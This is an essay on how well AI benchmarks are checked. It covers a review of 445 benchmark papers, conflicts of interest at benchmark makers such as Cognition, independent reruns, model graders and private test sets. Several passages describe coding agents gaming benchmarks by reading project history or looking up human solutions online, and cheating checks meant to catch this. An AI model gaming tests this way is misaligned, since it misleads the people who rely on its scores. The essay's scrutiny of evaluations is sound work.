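Sunkavalli's audit lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded all the Portuguese essays but before it had graded the English ones. Sunkavalli could still measure the 45-point shift from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 on the Portuguese essays, but couldn't make the same comparison for the English essays.

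## Who checks the benchmarks, and what goes unchecked?

Most people who read a benchmark score can't tell whether the answer key is right, how often the grader makes mistakes or whether the pass mark makes sense, so they have to trust that somebody has checked. Questions about benchmarks' reliability are growing, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives the best count of how often benchmark developers try to answer these questions.

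### What 445 papers reported

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then cut these to 522, mostly by discarding papers that didn't create a new benchmark. Finally, 29 experts read those 522 papers and kept 445.

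The team tested the screening model on 50 papers. The model found eight of the nine that people would have included, and let through two that they would have left out. With only nine relevant papers in the sample, the share it missed across the whole screening could be as high as almost half. The missed papers would distort the results only if they differed from the ones it found.

An expert then answered a standard list of questions about each paper. A second expert did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement beyond chance was 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the two experts giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so the shares below are approximate.

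| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used a model grader for at least some of the scoring | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, because they were for concepts such as harmlessness that researchers define differently. But the experts judged that nearly all the papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions. Authors may therefore be less to blame for exaggerated claims than the people who quote their scores, although it is easy to stay within a vague definition.

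Bean and colleagues also list only 23 papers, or about 5%, that compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Such a comparison could test whether scores on a medical exam predict how well a model supports doctors in practice. The paper reports a higher overall figure of 31.2%, but this seems to consist mostly of 119 papers that were counted because the experts considered the benchmark itself realistic.

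The review's list of questions covered which scoring method each benchmark used and whether the method looked suitable, but not whether anyone had measured the grader's errors. The review therefore doesn't show how many of the benchmarks with model graders had checked those graders against human judgments.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and only 33 of the papers it covers came entirely from industry. Its figures are also getting old. Model graders have probably become more common since 2024, and at least three of the nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's current index use them.

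### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, and say which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking whether a strict answer format is costing models marks.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, preferably by random sampling.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
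5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some tasks back.
6. Report the uncertainty of scores and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability, and discuss its limits.

Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GSM8K did well on several points, since its creators wrote new questions, had people check them and described the ability they had in mind. But its creators didn't analyse the models' errors, and Bean and colleagues recommend adding a set of unpublished questions. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning in general.

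The eight recommendations are sensible, and a benchmark that followed them would be better than most, but none deals specifically with the accuracy of model graders or with where to set the pass mark. The closest is that authors should check the accuracy and bias of software that extracts answers from a model's text. A team could follow all eight and still use a pass mark that no working professional would accept.

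### When the maker does the checking

A benchmark's maker has the tasks, the grader and the records of every run, so nobody is better placed to find its faults. But the maker also wants people to use the benchmark, and may have products to sell.

Cognition sells Devin and also trains its own models, including SWE-2, which it launched in September. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) leads with a result on FrontierCode 1.1, where SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition didn't make, the same post shows SWE-2 trailing Claude Fable 5.1 by 28.5 points. A month later, SWE-2 came sixth of the eight models that Cognition compared on FrontierCode 2.0.

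Cognition published all of these results, including the unflattering ones, which is a good reason not to suspect it of fixing the scores. But even an honest company has a conflict of interest here, because if it decides what good code looks like for its benchmark, it will probably train its models towards the same idea of good code.

The main evidence for FrontierCode's accuracy is the 81% reduction in errors that Lu and colleagues report. They describe it once as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and once as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". If both statements refer to the same outputs and the same rival benchmark, both can be true only if false negatives also fell by 81%. That would be quite a coincidence, and it seems more likely that somebody used one figure for two different measures.

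A relative figure also depends on the other benchmark's error rate. An 81% reduction would leave FrontierCode passing about 4% of bad patches if SWE-Bench Pro passed 20%, but about 1% if SWE-Bench Pro passed 5%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so it was an easy benchmark to improve on.

Lu and colleagues say they got the figure by analysing agents' runs, but they don't explain who decided which grades were wrong or by what standard. If reviewers used the maintainer's own criteria, they would count a grade as wrong when the software misapplied a criterion, but not when the criterion itself was unreasonable. They would then accept the LOG_WARNING patch's score of zero, which it received for sending part of a message by a different route.

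No outsider appears to have checked the 81%. The figure also applies to the first version of the benchmark, and FrontierCode 2.0 has many more blocking criteria and more demanding tasks. Cognition says it audited the new tasks more rigorously, and one automated audit found a security vulnerability in the code that an open-source project had adopted. That is good evidence that the audits can find subtle faults in reference solutions, but it doesn't measure how often the finished grader is wrong.

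A benchmark maker's claims can go untested in public for months, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the benchmark in September 2025 as more realistic and more resistant to contamination than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended it the following February and didn't publish the 30% estimate until July. Scale AI's precautions mostly addressed contamination, but code that no model has seen can still come with tests that reject a correct solution.

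OpenAI wasn't a neutral auditor either, since its own models compete on these benchmarks. The best protection against a conflict of interest is to publish each fault, such as the test that required a function name nobody had mentioned, so readers can judge them for themselves.

### What a rerun can find

A developer can choose the most flattering way to run its own model. Independent testers can rerun the benchmark to find out whether the published score depends on an unusual prompt, a custom harness or a lucky attempt. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs.

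Reruns also expose faults in the service that delivers a model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found differences in the scores of every model it tested. Some hosts returned errors or empty answers, and others cut off answers below the token limit they advertised. One never received the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. (OpenRouter, a company that connects users to many hosts, paid for part of this experiment. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

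Rerunning a benchmark sometimes uncovers a way to cheat. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that one standard setup let the agent read each project's full history. The Center hid the history and blocked the agent's access to GitHub, where it might have looked up the human solution. It warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that the official copies of the tasks may still have the same flaw.

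None of this tests the grader. The invented grader from earlier gave 45% to a model with a true success rate of 40%. If ten independent organisations repeated the run with it, they would all get about 45%. Their agreement would show that the measurement is reliable, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the score is right.

Some apparent confirmations of a benchmark score just repeat the original result. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode 1.1 on its website, but it openly states that the results come from Cognition's leaderboard, so the two sites report a single measurement. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but a benchmark with known faults may be no worse than one that outsiders can't inspect.

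### Artificial Analysis's graders

Artificial Analysis goes further than most independent testers, and it publishes enough about its methods to show which parts it tests. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes its version of FrontierCode 2.0, whose private tasks Cognition lets it run. Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's 132 tasks, tests, rubrics and checks for cheating. It makes three attempts at each task and has GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, apply the rubric.

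This checks Cognition's reported scores, but it reuses the maintainers' tests and blocking criteria, so a criterion that is too strict will affect both sets of results. The choice of grading model could help assess the model grader, but only if Artificial Analysis graded the same patches with both models and published how often they disagreed. Comparing its scores with Cognition's would not isolate the grader's effect, because scores also vary between runs.

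Under FrontierCode's methodology, a patch that clears every blocking check scores between 70% and 100%, and any other patch scores zero. One wrong verdict on a blocking check can change an attempt's score by 70 points or more, while wrong verdicts on all the other checks combined can change it by at most 30. An outside audit should therefore start with the blocking checks.

Artificial Analysis changed the grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA, a Scale AI benchmark of questions about how a codebase works. It reworded 127 of the 1,306 criteria to make verdicts more consistent and had GPT-6 Luna vote five times on each criterion. It also published the dataset and the grader's settings, so anyone can repeat the grading or object to a criterion.

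This benchmark needs a grader that is accurate as well as consistent. Each of its 124 tasks has between 10 and 11 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these errors were independent, about 19% of perfect answers would fail. Five votes would remove only the random errors.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, to GPT-5.6 Luna, citing "strong agreement with human judgment in our grader validation". It gives no figures for that agreement, but reports that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. The change of grader therefore made little difference to the index, but we can't tell from this whether both graders were accurate or shared the same errors.

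The missing figures would be easy to publish. As on PRBench, an OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's models and their rivals, so the figures should include the grader's error rate on each developer's models. The risk of bias is probably small where the grader only has to compare a short answer with a key.

Independent testers correct faults when they find them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) fixed errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of its own test of long documents. It also changed the software for SciCode, a science programming benchmark, so that slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure. Its catalogue of tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, now lists SciCode as "Under review".

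The routine checks are more one-sided. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a Claude model reads the complete record of every attempt that passes the tests and gives it a zero if the agent cheated. Failed attempts get no matching review, so the check can only lower scores. Reviewing failed attempts would evidently have been useful too, since version 4.1 corrected some test programs that had rejected valid solutions.

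Even an independent tester has commercial relationships with the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis announced in November that it had worked with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark for work with complex visual files. This is another reason to want published error rates instead of assurances, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

METR's maintainer study tested the grader and the pass mark together, with only four reviewers and 296 patches. Few groups have done anything similar, which is surprising given how many now spend large sums rerunning the same benchmarks.

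### Official guidance

Public bodies mostly give advice. The publications described earlier from NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science all deal with which conclusions a score can support, but developers can ignore this advice without penalty.

Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes research, including the comparison of token budgets described earlier, but it isn't a regulator and can't make the owner of a commercial benchmark open it for inspection.

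Bean and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, refers to benchmarks in its provisions on assessing risk, so a poor benchmark could have legal consequences there. The EU set out the details in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories are expected to run valid, reproducible evaluations of models that might pose the most serious risks, and in many cases to use independent evaluators.

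These provisions concern dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. They don't cover a coding score in a product announcement, and they set no minimum for how closely a model grader must agree with experts. Someone who buys a coding agent because of its FrontierCode score is relying on Cognition's checks, not official ones.

### Secret tasks and outside audits

Models may train on a benchmark's published tasks, and agents with internet access can look up the answers during the test. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks, tests and reference solutions, and copies exist elsewhere online, so Artificial Analysis uses a model to check whether agents that passed had looked up the answer.

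Private benchmarks have therefore become more popular. In September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40%. In version 5.0, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the benchmarks it marks as private add up to 60% of the weight.

When a benchmark is private, outsiders can't find its mistakes. Because the material was available to them, researchers could check all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, find wrong answers in MMLU's answer key and show that broken patches passed SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has published a comparable list of faults in FrontierCode, but only a small group has been able to look for them, so the lack of reported faults is much weaker evidence of quality than it would be for a public benchmark.

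Private benchmark tasks are also not fully secret, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. Cognition says it won't release its tasks for now but will open the evaluation to all model developers. Keeping the tasks out of training data then depends partly on the developers choosing not to train on them.

Several benchmarks have tried to combine some of the benefits of public and private benchmarks. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, keeps its solutions private and grades answers on an official server. Outsiders can look for ambiguous questions, but they can't confirm that the solutions are right, which most needs checking when the problems are hard.

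Another approach is to publish some of the questions and hold back the rest, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The public questions let people judge the style and quality of the test. They are a fair guide to errors in the hidden part only if the maker picked them at random, and a maker will be tempted to show its best ones. If the two parts are equally difficult, a large gap between a model's scores on them is a sign of contamination.

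Cognition's arrangement with Artificial Analysis is the most promising compromise because it shows that a benchmark maker can share private tasks with an outsider. Artificial Analysis has so far used this access to run models, but the same access would be enough to audit the grades.

Such an audit could be quite small. The auditor would randomly pick 100 patches that passed every blocking check and 100 that didn't, then have maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria judge them without seeing the grades. If the maintainers rejected 5 of the 100 passing patches, the share of undeserved passes would probably be between 2% and 11%. If they rejected none, the share could still be as high as about 3%. The other 100 patches would show how often FrontierCode gives zero to work that a maintainer would merge, which can't be learned from Cognition's 81% or from any rerun.

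The sample should also include human patches that the projects had merged, for the same reason METR included them. Only a few people would see the tasks, and they could agree to keep them confidential. The auditor could publish the error rates and a handful of disputed cases from tasks that Cognition no longer uses.

### Which checks exist for five leading benchmarks

The table covers published checks. A developer or customer may have done others privately. "None found" means no such check seems to be public, and "not used" means the benchmark has no component of that kind.

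| Benchmark | Answer key | Tests | Model grader | Pass mark | Prediction of real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Not used | OpenAI, its maker; Wang and colleagues | Not used | METR, with four maintainers | None found |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Not used | OpenAI; Center for AI Safety (ways to cheat) | Not used | None found | None found |
| FrontierCode | Not used | Lu and colleagues, its makers | Lu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | None found |
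| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues; FutureHouse (chemistry and biology) | Not used | Artificial Analysis, without figures | Set by the key | None found |
| GDPval | Not used | Not used | OpenAI, its maker | None found | OpenAI estimated time savings but didn't observe any |

Outsiders have mostly checked the parts of benchmarks that have definite right and wrong answers. They have checked pass marks much less, and the only outside check is METR's study, which covered three Python projects and models that are now more than a year old.

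The last column is empty partly because the trials described earlier weren't designed to fill it. They measured whether people did better with AI than without it, usually with whichever models were best at the time. To find out whether a benchmark predicts such results, researchers would have to give comparable groups of people models with different scores and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better. The Oxford medical trial assigned people to three models, but three is too few, because even if scores had nothing to do with results, the models would rank in the order of their scores one time in six. With five models, that would happen by chance once in 120 times.
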